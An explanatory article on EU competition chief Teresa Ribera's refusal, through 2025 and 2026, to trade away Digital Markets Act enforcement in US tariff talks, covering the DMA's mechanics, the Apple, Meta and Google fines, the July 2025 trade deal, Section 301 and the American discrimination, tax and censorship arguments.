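# Teresa Ribera's stance against US pressure over EU digital and competition rules

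## The EU rules, the officials who enforce them and the US trade measures

Teresa Ribera, a Spanish lawyer and former environment minister, has been the European Commission's executive vice-president in charge of competition since December 2024. Throughout 2025 she said publicly that the EU would not bargain over the Digital Markets Act (DMA) or EU competition enforcement in its trade talks with the Trump administration. The DMA is an EU law that sets obligations in advance for the largest digital platforms, while competition enforcement is the Commission's older power to punish companies that abuse a dominant position.

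The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces both sets of rules and negotiates trade agreements for the 27 member states. The officials who fine Apple therefore work in the same institution as those who ask the US for lower tariffs on cars, and Ribera's position depends on keeping the two jobs separate.

### How the Digital Markets Act works

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) binds only companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that businesses need to reach customers, and holds an entrenched position or is expected to hold one soon. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it offers the same service in at least three member states and has had either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last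 year. The presumption also requires the service to have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. The service must belong to one of ten categories, which include search engines, social networks, operating systems, browsers, cloud computing and online advertising.

A company that crosses the thresholds must report itself within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that it should be exempt despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller company after a market investigation. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first report on how the DMA has worked, lists seven gatekeepers with a total of 23 services: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Five of these are American.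 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is Chinese, and Booking.com is run from Amsterdam but belongs to an American group. The thresholds do not depend on nationality, but the American complaint of discrimination is based on that list.

Gatekeepers have six months from designation to comply. For example, they may not combine a user's personal data across services without consent, and they must let businesses on their platforms promote offers made elsewhere. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings, demand data and documents, and inspect the company's premises. It then sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company can examine the file and reply. The Commission then either closes the case or issues a non-compliance decision, which orders the company to stop and may include a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum rises to 20% if the company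 repeats the same infringement within eight years. A company that ignores the order risks further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

Few disputes get that far. The Commission relies mainly on what it calls regulatory dialogue, which in practice means long negotiations with each gatekeeper over how it will comply. By April 2026 it had opened seven non-compliance proceedings, of which two had ended in fines, one had closed without a finding of breach, and four were still open.

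Under competition law, the Commission has to define a market, show that a company dominates it, and prove that particular conduct abused that dominance, all after the conduct has taken place. Under the DMA it can skip those steps, because designation has already settled which companies are bound and the law lists what they must do. In its 2026 review, the Commission argued that case-by-case enforcement would have cost more and taken much longer to produce the same benefits, if it produced them at all. This was the Commission's own assessment of a law it enforces, made after two years. Some gatekeepers told it during the review that the costs were high enough to justify abolishing the DMA or substantially rewriting it. The Commission is probably right about speed, at least. Its competition case over Google's shopping service opened in 2010 and produced a fine in 2017, while the first DMA fines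 took thirteen months. Gatekeepers are still subject to competition law as well as the DMA, and the fine on Google over adtech (the software and exchanges through which online display advertising is bought and sold) came under competition law.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and transparency online, is separate from the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It is the main target of American accusations that the EU censors speech, which have little to do with app-store terms or advertising data. The EU passed the two laws as a package, and American and European politicians often mention them together, so it is easy to confuse arguments about one with arguments about the other.

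AI is part of the dispute mainly because several gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, are also leading AI and cloud companies. The Commission included a separate questionnaire on AI in its review of the DMA. It concluded that the law needed no amendment, but said it would look further at whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. In November 2025 it had also begun investigating whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers for cloud computing.

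### The Apple and Meta decisions of April 2025

In February 2025 Ribera said that the first decisions under the DMA would come in March, but the Commission issued them on 23 April. The law asks the Commission to try to finish within twelve months of opening proceedings. It had opened both proceedings on 25 March 2024, so it could have met the target in March but missed it by about four weeks.

The Apple case concerned "steering", which means directing customers from an app to offers elsewhere. Developers may have to pay Apple a commission on subscriptions sold inside an iPhone app, so they would often prefer to send customers to a website, where the price can be lower. The DMA obliges Apple to let them do this free of charge. In its press release *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the European Commission said it had found that Apple's technical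 and commercial restrictions kept developers from telling customers directly about cheaper offers, and that Apple had failed to show the restrictions were necessary and proportionate. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and ordered it to remove them.

The Commission fined Meta €200 million. From November 2023, Meta had made EU users of Facebook and Instagram choose between letting it combine their personal data for targeted advertising and paying a monthly subscription for a service without advertisements. The DMA requires a less personalised but equivalent alternative for people who refuse consent, and the Commission found that Meta offered none. The fine covers only the period from March 2024, when the obligations took effect, to November 2024, when Meta introduced another free version that it said used less data. When it imposed the fine, the Commission was still assessing whether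 that version complied with the DMA.

Both companies had 60 days to comply. The same day, the Commission closed another investigation into Apple, which had redesigned the screen on which iPhone users choose a browser. It also removed Facebook Marketplace from the list of regulated services because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. But it told Apple that, in its preliminary view, the company's terms for developers who distribute apps outside the App Store, including a new fee, broke the DMA.

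Jones and Schultz (2025), in *EU Commission fines Apple, Meta over digital law breaches*, put Apple's fine at $572 million. That is roughly 0.15% of Apple's sales of about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, against a legal maximum of 10%. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the decisions but doubted that such low fines would change how the companies behave (*Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). The Commission said that it had weighed the gravity and duration of the breaches, and noted that these were its first non-compliance decisions under the DMA. Ribera called the action "firm but balanced". Fines this far below the maximum would be expected both from a regulator using a new law for the first time and from one that did not want to provoke the White House. The Commission's announcement does not show which explanation is right.

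### Who decides

Ribera cannot fine a company on her own. The Commission's major decisions are made by the College, which consists of all 27 commissioners and can settle disagreements by simple majority. Before a draft decision reaches the College, the commissioners' personal staffs, called cabinets, negotiate over it, and a commissioner who dislikes the draft can try to slow it down at that stage.

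Responsibility for the DMA is also split. According to the European Commission's portfolio page *Teresa Ribera*, she oversees competition policy and is to ensure "rapid and effective enforcement actions" under the DMA, alongside a large climate and industry brief. The Commission's *Henna Virkkunen* assigns the same task, in almost the same words, to the Finnish executive vice-president for technology, together with enforcement of the DSA. Both are therefore politically responsible for DMA decisions, while Ribera handles competition cases against digital companies and Virkkunen handles DSA cases.

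The two took a similar line in public. On 1 September 2025, Virkkunen shared a letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, on social media and described both laws as sovereign and non-discriminatory (LaPresse, *Digital EU at US Congress*, 2025).

Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, handles the negotiations with the US. He has no enforcement role under the DMA, but he has a vote in the College, as every commissioner does. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, assigns the portfolios and controls the College's agenda. Her mission letter to Virkkunen said that all members of the College are equal, but also that Virkkunen would work "under my guidance" on everything in the letter (European Commission, 2024). Von der Leyen also concluded the tariff deal with Donald Trump in person. She was better placed than anyone else in the Commission to weigh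 a platform fine against a car tariff.

The Commission cannot rewrite the DMA in a trade negotiation, because an amendment needs the approval of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the member states' ministers sit. It has more discretion over enforcement. When it finds a breach it must adopt a non-compliance decision, but the twelve-month timetable is only an aim, and the law allows a fine but does not require one. Trade pressure could therefore affect when a decision comes and how much the company is fined, if at all, without any change to the law.

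### The July 2025 trade deal

In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on imports from all US trading partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions* (2026) identifies two legal bases: a 1977 emergency powers act and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. On 27 July von der Leyen and Trump agreed in Scotland on a 15% tariff for most EU goods. The EU had adopted countermeasures three days earlier and suspended them from 7 August.

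The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) set out the details on 21 August. For most goods the 15% rate includes the ordinary US tariff, so it is a ceiling except where the ordinary tariff was already higher. The US charges only the ordinary rate on aircraft, generic medicines and a few other products. In return the EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods and said it intended to buy $750 billion of US energy by 2028 and at least $40 billion of US AI chips. The German Marshall Fund (2025), an American think tank, pointed out that the document is not legally binding.

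European cars then faced a US tariff of 27.5%, made up of a 25% national security tariff and the ordinary 2.5%. The US promised to lower the total to 15% once the Commission had formally proposed the law cutting the EU's own tariffs, with the cut backdated to the first day of that month. The Commission made the proposal on 28 August, but the US did not put the cut into effect until late September. The fine on Google fell due in the weeks between, when the Trump administration could still withhold the cut. Steel and aluminium got no cut. Thompson Hine's *Details Emerge on the U.S.-EU Trade Deal Announced in July* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the rate on both as 50%, and the two sides agreed only to consider cooperating, possibly through quotas that would let some metal in at a lower tariff.

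In the joint statement, the two sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirms that it will not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms operators want to charge the platforms that generate most internet traffic. Both sides also promise not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not mention the DMA or the DSA. The Commission almost certainly kept them out deliberately, because the text does mention the EU's deforestation regulation, its carbon border levy and its two corporate sustainability directives, and on each of them the EU promises to address American concerns or soften the effects. However, the statement does not define "unjustified" barriers, and an American negotiator could reasonably argue that the DMA is one.

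### How a Section 301 case proceeds

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 was the obvious tool if the US wanted to retaliate specifically against the digital rules. It lets the US Trade Representative, the official who runs American trade policy, investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) describes the procedure. A company or other interested party can file a petition, which the Trade Representative must accept or reject within 45 days, or the Trade Representative can start a case without a petition. Either way, the office publishes a notice, takes public comments, and must ask the foreign government for consultations.

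The central question is whether the practice burdens or restricts US commerce, which includes services and investment, so a law about app stores could qualify. If the practice also violates a trade agreement or is "unjustifiable", the Trade Representative must act. If it is "unreasonable or discriminatory", action is optional, and the American complaint about the DMA fits best in this category. In cases that involve no trade agreement, the decision is due within twelve months. The response can be a tariff or another import restriction, the withdrawal of trade concessions, or a binding agreement in which the other government drops the practice or pays compensation. A tariff need not fall on the sector in dispute, so a dispute over software could lead to tariffs on European cars or wine. Measures lapse after four years unless someone asks to continue them and the Trade Representative reviews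 the case.

By October 2026 the second Trump administration had opened six Section 301 investigations, none of them into the EU's digital rules. It needed Section 301 more after February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs it had imposed under emergency powers. The nearest precedent is the case the Trade Representative opened against Brazil in July 2025 over digital trade, electronic payments and other matters. A 25% tariff followed a year later, with exemptions for some goods.

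## Ribera's case for keeping the rules out of trade talks

Ribera made her case mainly in interviews. Throughout 2025 she said, with little variation, that the EU would listen to American concerns but would not change its laws to settle them. Her tone hardened, however. She was conciliatory in April, said in August that the EU should be ready to give up the trade deal, and accused the US of blackmail in November.

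### From values to sovereignty, February to June 2025

Reuters interviewed Ribera in London on 17 February, and TimesLIVE's *EU antitrust chief says Trump has upended Europe-US relations* (2025) carries the interview in full. She said the EU needed to be "flexible" and hear the White House out on trade, but would not "transact" on human rights, European unity, democracy or values. The Americans should explain any concern they had, she said, and "bullying" was no way to enter a negotiation. She added that companies want a predictable legal framework, and wondered why nobody was demanding one from Trump. She also said Elon Musk's role in the administration would not affect the Commission's investigation of his social network X.

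Ribera's position was firmer than that of the trade commissioner, Šefčovič, who had offered the week before to discuss "anything" that might prevent a trade war (Meyer, 2025, *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*). But her appeal to human rights and democracy is an odd defence of rules about app-store commissions. It is a much better defence of the DSA, which US Vice-President JD Vance had attacked a few days earlier.

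PYMNTS's *EU's Teresa Ribera Looks to Thread the Trans-Atlantic Needle on the DMA* (2025) described Ribera's tone in Washington as cautious and conciliatory on 2 April, the day Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world. The next day she told an audience at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the EU would stay "firm and open" and try to clear up misunderstandings, according to Golden's *The European Commission's Teresa Ribera* (2025).

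She also told journalists that day that the DMA's "credibility" depended on enforcement, but that large fines were unlikely because the companies had no long history of breaking these particular rules (Hirst, 2025, *DMA's 'credibility' requires enforcement, says EU's Ribera*). The modest fines on Apple and Meta followed three weeks later.

By June she was relying on sovereignty, an argument that covers any law the EU passes. *EU Competition Chief says Bloc 'Won't Compromise Sovereignty' in Talks with U.S* (2025), published by The Capitol Forum on 30 June, quotes her as saying, "It is good to talk about technology. We don't talk about sovereignty." When Bloomberg TV asked whether changes to the DMA were part of the tariff talks, she replied, "Of course not," and appealed to reciprocity: "We do not challenge the US on how they adopt regulations" (quoted in Verdict). She argued that the EU deserved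 the same respect, and repeated the word "respect" to the regulatory news service MLex. *EU tech rules warrant 'respect,' not foreign meddling, antitrust chief Ribera says* (Crofts and Hirst, 2025) notes that she extended the refusal to the EU's climate taxes on imports.

### What she was willing to discuss

Ribera was willing to discuss compliance with the companies. On 2 June she said that enforcement was not "linked to any other negotiations", but that her staff were discussing compliance with Apple and Meta, according to Agence Europe's *Application of digital rules in EU* (2025). When Apple published new terms for developers at the end of June, she welcomed them as a sign that a company accepts the law even when it thinks the law is unfair. The Coalition for App Fairness, whose members include Spotify and Epic Games, called the same terms "sham compliance".

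She was also open to talking with American officials. In April she had met Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law. That same day, he compared DMA fines to a tax on American companies. She told The Capitol Forum that the first Trump administration had been in "full conversation" with the EU while the DMA was being drafted.

In late June, the German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Commission officials were working on a committee to consult the US about applying the digital rules to American companies. When The Capitol Forum asked Ribera whether this was true, she answered, "Not to the extent I know," and added that it was "not part of any discussion". The first half of that answer is weaker than a plain no. She shared responsibility for the DMA and would surely have known about a finished plan, but the trade negotiators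 or von der Leyen's cabinet could have been considering one without telling her.

Ribera had also given Handelsblatt an interview. According to Stieffatre's *Under pressure from US, European Commission continues to deny any relaxation*, she told the newspaper that if regulation caused "problems", she favoured a dialogue "both with companies and with the political forces involved". She said she would not "tolerate" other countries telling the EU which laws to have.

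The denial and the offer are compatible if hearing a complaint differs from consulting someone about a case, but in practice the two are close. An American official who complains about the Apple investigation is commenting on enforcement, and Ribera did not say at what point she would end such a conversation. A Commission spokesperson was clearer on 30 June, saying that the EU would not adjust even the implementation of its laws to suit other countries.

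### The letter to EDRi and the threat to give up the deal

On 6 August, ten days after the handshake deal in Scotland, the Commission set out its formal position in a written reply to EDRi, which had written to Ribera and Virkkunen about reports that DMA enforcement might be part of the trade talks. Officials from the two departments that enforce the DMA replied on the commissioners' behalf. The European Commission's *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement* (2025) says that EU legislation is "non-negotiable", that digital rules "are not linked to trade negotiations", and that the negotiations "have no bearing" on its work to make gatekeepers comply. The Commission also promises enforcement that is neutral, based on evidence and as swift as possible, and cites completed cases as proof.

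The officials could speak for their own work on the cases but not for the College. The Google fine stalled in September at a level above theirs.

Three weeks after the letter, Ribera told the Financial Times that the EU must be prepared to walk away from the trade deal if Trump acted on his latest threat. He had just threatened tariffs and export controls against countries whose technology rules "discriminate" against the US. "We cannot be subject to the will of a third country," she said in the interview, which The Irish Times republished as *Stand up to Trump on Big Tech, says EU antitrust chief*. She said the EU's negotiators had been "nice" in order to rebuild trust, and that if Trump broke that trust, the EU should return to the limits it had set at the start. She also questioned the promised purchases of American energy and weapons, pointing out that the Commission buys neither.

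The letter treats trade and enforcement as separate issues. Ribera linked them, but in the opposite way from Washington. She argued that if the US attacked the rules, the EU should give up the trade deal to keep them. A government can easily declare its laws non-negotiable, but if the other side retaliates, it has to choose what to lose. Ribera's position was more complete because it addressed that choice, which the letter leaves out.

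She could not carry out the threat herself, but the Parliament and the member states could, because they still had to approve the EU's tariff cuts. She was also openly criticising a deal that von der Leyen had praised for its "stability and predictability", and Courthouse News read her threat as a challenge to the Commission's own response. The European Policy Centre's *Chorus of Dismay Grows Over EU–US Trade Deal* noted that Stéphane Séjourné, the French executive vice-president for industry, had also spoken out against Trump's threat.

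People involved in the talks told the Financial Times that the US had pressed for changes to the digital rules. So the US had linked the rules to trade, and the formal statement that they "are not linked" to trade negotiations describes what the EU was willing to concede.

### "Blackmail", and the critics at home

On 24 November the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered lower steel and aluminium tariffs in return for a more "balanced" approach to technology regulation. Ribera answered that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation". According to Reuters' *European digital rule-book not up for negotiation, says EU's Ribera* (2025), she argued that Europeans had adopted the rules to ensure fair markets and protect consumers, and that the Commission had a duty to defend them. Later that week she described the US offer to POLITICO as "blackmail".

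Schild (2025), in *US Coercion and EU Responses*, argues that the American threats meet the definition of economic coercion in the anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 EU law that allows trade and market-access measures in response. The definition covers applying or threatening trade measures to make the EU change a law. Lutnick's offer is a slightly awkward fit, because the US had imposed the steel tariffs months earlier on national security grounds and was now offering to relax them. An American negotiator would call that a bargain, but the tariffs would stay until the EU changed its rules, and the difference must have looked small from Brussels.

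Not all of her colleagues wanted to follow her. On 28 November, Thomas reported in *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words* that officials expected the Commission to keep trying to calm American concerns about both digital laws. In public, however, they came to sound more alike. In mid-December, Šefčovič promised to "protect our tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025).

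By December 2025 Ribera was arguing with Europeans as much as with Americans. The Commission was rewriting several environmental and business laws to reduce paperwork, and she thought some of this "simplification" was really deregulation. At a Bruegel think tank event on 4 December, she called that approach "Trumpian" and said that yielding to outside pressure would mean "denying our soul and our identity", according to Bion's *Teresa Ribera warns against temptation to embrace "'Trumpian' approach*. ION Analytics' *European champions, innovation, sovereignty debates mark 'complicated' 2025* (2025) reports that two weeks later she said green and digital policy were under attack from outside the EU and "in many cases, from insiders". It also reports her complaint that the EU had spent the year defending and simplifying when it should have been making proposals.

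In her last interview of the year, with the Financial Times on 26 December, Ribera addressed the two disputes together. Asia Business Daily's *EU's No. 2* reports that she said the EU should listen to the Trump administration's concerns but refuse to scrap its laws on supply chains, deforestation and social media, because Europe was bound to lose a "race to the bottom". The EU had already agreed in the August joint statement to soften some of these environmental rules, so she was defending a position that the Commission had partly abandoned.

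### How well her arguments hold

That retreat complicates the argument from sovereignty. The EU plainly has the right to legislate for its own market, but that right only establishes who decides, and a sovereign parliament can choose to trade a law away. Governments do so whenever they sign a trade agreement that requires new legislation. The appeal to reciprocity is weaker still, because the EU does challenge American laws. In 2022 it objected to the electric-car subsidies in the US Inflation Reduction Act as discriminatory, and the two sides set up a task force to discuss them.

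From November, Ribera more often used her strongest argument. Crofts (2025), in *Ribera fights to safeguard rulebook after first year as EU competition chief*, reported that she now treated the power to regulate companies as a "rule of law" issue and warned against foreign meddling in enforcement. The argument applies to individual cases, where the Commission acts more like a prosecutor than a legislature, and it would hold even if the DMA were a bad law. Küsters (2026) sets out the legal basis in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*. The EU treaties require the Commission to be completely independent. It may choose which cases to take first, but Küsters argues that it may not decline to act on a confirmed breach for reasons unrelated to the DMA, such as trade. A court could annul a decision made mainly for such a reason, although the standard of proof is high and nobody has tested the point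 under the DMA.

Ribera repeatedly argued for equal treatment. American technology companies "are making great profits out of this market", she said in August, and had to obey the same laws as everyone else wherever they were based. In April she had pointed out that the US does the same. When it enforces its own regulations or collects tax, it looks at where a company works and earns its profits, she said in remarks quoted in Balanced Economy's *Teresa Ribera defends Digital Markets Act in wake of US tariffs*. She also saw a contradiction in American officials wanting more choice for users at home while attacking a European law with the same aim. Her arguments answer the accusation that the Commission picks its targets by nationality, but they do not explain why the thresholds apply mainly to American companies, which is the harder part of the discrimination charge.

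Her claim about speed and cost has held up less well. She told The Capitol Forum in June 2025 that setting conditions in advance was "more effective, efficient and cheaper" than the American method of suing afterwards, when a remedy "may arrive too late". That was reasonable two months after the first fines. By April 2026, members of the European Parliament were complaining about slow procedures and too few staff. Ribera said she could understand the complaint, but that decisions had to survive in court, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*. The DMA shortens investigations, but companies can still appeal against decisions made under it, just as they can against competition fines.

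Küsters also tried to measure whether enforcement slowed after Trump took office, using a database of official DMA documents kept by two universities. Between March 2024 and the inauguration in January 2025, the Commission issued 1.34 formal decisions a month. From then until May 2026 it issued 0.85, a fall of 37%, even though its total output of documents rose by 18%. Records of workshops with outside groups fell from twelve to four. Each rate is based on only about fourteen decisions, so a handful more would have changed the result, and the database is selective. Küsters accepts that a maturing law or a lack of staff could explain the fall. The figures neither show that Ribera gave way nor support a claim of swift enforcement. In any case, speed is a reason to like the DMA and has little to do with whether the EU should bargain over it.

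In her August interview, Ribera warned against "being subordinated to others' interests", reflecting a fear throughout the interview that one concession leads to the next. Schild makes the argument more fully, saying that giving in would reward coercion and encourage Washington to use it again. Events fit this argument reasonably well, as Trump made his new threat within days of the joint statement and Lutnick made his demand three months later. But the EU had refused to make concessions on the digital rules in July, so the threats might equally have continued because Washington had not yet got what it wanted.

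Schild also explains that refusing is dangerous because the US can escalate further than the EU can. European countries depend on the US for their own security and for military support to Ukraine. Sabine Weyand, the Commission's most senior trade official, said of the July talks that "these were not negotiations". Schild therefore advises against using the anti-coercion instrument and suggests compensating the industries that US tariffs hit, while Europe reduces its military dependence over the longer term. The same objection applies to Ribera's threat to walk away from the deal. Doing so would have exposed European carmakers to higher tariffs again, and she did not say how the EU would cope if Washington then brought Ukraine into the dispute.

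### Restatements in 2026

On 13 January 2026, Ribera said in Brussels that the Commission had "the right and the constitutional obligation" to keep the market working (Barcos, 2026). She added that Europe was open for business but should not be the "Wild West".

Later that month Ribera defended enforcing the rules discreetly. She told reporters that many problems had been solved "in a very discreet manner", to the benefit of consumers, according to Corlin's *EU Competition chief defends 'discreet' handling of big tech cases*. The Commission was then detailing how Google should give rival search engines and AI developers access to its services, which Ribera described as help. This is a sensible way to run a law whose purpose is compliance, but it makes her claim of independence harder to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commission has solved a problem discreetly or quietly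 dropped it.

In March she made her case directly to the companies. Reuters' *EU antitrust chief meets Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon CEOs amidst AI scrutiny* (2026) listed her appointments for a week in the US, including first meetings in San Francisco with Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI. She told the heads of Google, Amazon and Meta that the rules for large platforms were not negotiable, according to *EU antitrust chief uses US visit to warn against power politics* (Hirst and Crofts, 2026). She did not meet Ferguson on this trip.

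On 27 March she told a competition law conference in Washington that the DMA was "nothing related to trade". Hirst and Crofts (2026) reported in *Ribera defends EU DMA against bias, user experience criticism* that she again offered companies a dialogue about compliance, provided it involved "sincere engagement" and did not become a "kind of permanent circumvention". In an interview the same day at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, she said that if anyone challenged the EU's "sovereign right to regulate, we will stand firm".

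Five days later the Commission announced that it was in talks with Washington about a dialogue on digital technologies and markets, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. Its stated purpose, cooperation, was vaguer than that of the committee Handelsblatt had described and Ribera had denied. How much the two differ in practice depends on whether American officials can use the dialogue to raise open DMA cases.

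## The US case against the rules and Ribera's replies

On 21 February 2025, four days after Ribera told Reuters that the EU would not "transact" on its values, Trump signed a memorandum against what its title calls "overseas extortion" of American companies. He threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or regulations were discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer money or intellectual property from American companies to the government or local firms it favours. A White House fact sheet the same day named the DMA and the DSA. Trump also told the Trade Representative to consider reopening old investigations of European digital services taxes, and to examine whether European policies encourage American companies to censor speech.

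The American case has changed little since then. US officials argue that the rules discriminate, that the fines amount to a tax, and that the EU censors speech. These complaints concern different laws, and the discrimination complaint is the hardest for Ribera to answer.

### Discrimination

Two days after the memorandum, Jim Jordan and Scott Fitzgerald, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust panel, wrote to Ribera. They complained that the DMA burdened American companies, gave European ones an advantage and could put valuable data in the hands of hostile countries. They asked her to brief the committee by 10 March. Ribera and Virkkunen replied jointly that the DMA applies to any company that meets its criteria, wherever it is based, and that the Commission seeks compliance rather than fines.

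American critics often say that six of the seven gatekeepers are American. That count includes the five based in the US and Booking, which has an American parent company. None of the seven has a European parent.

Trump went further in August 2025, saying that digital taxes and digital market rules "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology", in a statement quoted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026). He added that they give China's largest technology companies "a complete pass". The claim about China is wrong for the DMA, under which ByteDance is a designated gatekeeper. ByteDance challenged the designation in court and lost in July 2024.

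ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from large technology companies, makes a more careful argument. It accepts that countries may regulate their digital markets, but objects to rules designed to disadvantage a few American firms. There is some evidence that the DMA was designed this way. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, the German politician who steered the law through the European Parliament, told the Financial Times that it should concentrate on the largest American platforms and that the EU should not add a European gatekeeper "just to please Biden". The DMA's list of covered services also leaves out music streaming, where the market leader, Spotify, is Swedish.

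One member's interview does not show what the whole Parliament and 27 governments intended. The thresholds they adopted measure turnover, market value and users, and few, if any, European companies run a search engine, an app store or a social network on that scale. The usual European reply is that the list is mostly American because American companies dominate these markets.

The reply is correct, but it does not fully answer the complaint. American trade law can treat a policy as discriminatory if it denies American companies the treatment that local ones receive, regardless of intent. Much therefore depends on which European companies are compared with Apple. No European company of Apple's size escapes the rules, so a comparison between companies of equal size shows no discrimination. But smaller European companies compete with the gatekeepers for customers without bearing the same obligations,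 so a comparison within a market does show unequal treatment. The Commission would answer that this is the purpose of the law, because a company that controls access to a market can harm competition in ways that a small rival cannot. The same unequal treatment also benefits smaller American companies, including Epic Games, which has fought Apple over app-store terms in both the US and Europe.

The best evidence for Ribera's position comes from American courts. A week after the Commission fined Apple for restricting how app developers steer customers to outside offers, a federal judge in California found that the company had wilfully violated an order to let American developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Two federal courts had also found that Google illegally monopolised search and parts of the adtech market. These rulings make it hard to argue that only anti-American prejudice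 could explain European action against the same companies for similar conduct. American critics can still object to the method, because the rulings followed trials in which plaintiffs had to prove harm, whereas the DMA imposes its obligations without that proof.

### Fines as a tax or a tariff

Mark Zuckerberg made this argument on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, before Trump returned to office. He said the EU had made American technology companies pay more than $30 billion in penalties over the previous ten or twenty years. He called its use of competition rules "almost like a tariff" and wanted the US government to defend the companies. Later that month, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the EU's cases against Apple, Google and Meta were "a form of taxation". Jordan and Fitzgerald made the same complaint in their letter, as Ferguson did in April.

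Zuckerberg's total averages about $1.5 billion a year for the whole industry over twenty years. The DMA fines are small relative to the companies' turnover. Meta's €200 million fine was roughly 0.14% of its 2024 sales, and Apple's fine was about the same share of its own. The €890 million that the Commission fined Google under the DMA in July 2026 was about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 sales. Google's €2.95 billion adtech fine, imposed under competition law in September 2025, was larger, at about 1%.

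After the July 2026 fine, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the EU's penalties on Google alone exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The figure is plausible, since the two recent Google fines total €3.84 billion and the EU's 2026 budget is about €190 billion. Greer also had a point about who benefits, because once a fine is final, the money goes into the EU budget and reduces what member states pay in.

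However, a company can avoid a fine by obeying the law, but not a tax or a tariff. France's digital services tax, which Trump also opposes, takes 3% of covered revenue whether or not the company has done anything wrong. National governments levy such taxes, so Ribera has no say over them. The Commission also does not seem to be fining companies to raise money. Its fines on Apple and Meta were far below the 10% maximum, and Ribera had said beforehand that large fines were unlikely.

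Comparing fines with turnover leaves out part of the complaint, because complying can cost a company more than the fine. Apple earns commission on the sales that developers want to move elsewhere, and Meta warned investors in April 2025 that changing its advertising model could significantly reduce its European revenue. That is a reasonable objection to the obligations, but it would apply equally if the Commission never fined anyone, and it does not make the fines a tax.

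### Censorship

The angriest American statements are about censorship, the accusation that has the least to do with Ribera's work. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Vance attacked European "commissars" who, he said, had warned that they would shut down social media during unrest if they found hateful content. His target was the DSA, for which Virkkunen is responsible.

The House Judiciary Committee tried to document the charge in an interim staff report in July 2025, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*. Committee staff had obtained material from a Commission workshop where an exercise treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. They argued that the DSA affects what Americans can say because platforms usually write one set of content rules worldwide. The Commission rejected the accusation and said platforms make more than 99% of their moderation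 decisions under their own terms of service.

The committee's point about global rules is serious. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws, but it requires the largest platforms to reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public debate, and some of the speech involved is legal. A platform that could be fined up to 6% of its turnover might remove too much, and the Commission's statistic would include those removals among the platform's own decisions. A workshop exercise is weak evidence that this happens, though, since it binds nobody. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not a failure to remove posts.

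On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the US. The best known was Thierry Breton, the French former commissioner who had overseen the DSA's adoption. An American official called him the law's "mastermind". The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress views they opposed. Breton asked whether McCarthy's witch hunt was back and pointed out that the member states had unanimously supported the law.

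Breton's critics had their best example in a letter he sent Musk in August 2024, while still a commissioner. Writing before Musk interviewed Trump on X, he reminded Musk of his duties under the DSA. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. However, four of the five people on the list had never held power at the Commission, and the bans, imposed in the name of free speech, punished advocacy.

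Apart from her February remark about Musk and X, Ribera defended the DSA mainly in general terms, as she did three days after the visa bans. Her only enforcement role in the X case was her vote in the College. Even if the whole censorship charge were true, it would be a reason to change the DSA but not Apple's obligations to developers under the DMA. But American threats covered both laws, so she could not keep the DMA out of the argument by pointing to the difference.

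### From a draft agreement to an offer on steel

The pressure began in the trade talks. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on a draft "agreement on reciprocal trade" that covered the DMA and other disputed subjects, such as the EU's carbon border levy. Ribera denied that month that changes to the DMA were under discussion. The joint statement in August left the law out, so the American negotiators had evidently wanted more than they got.

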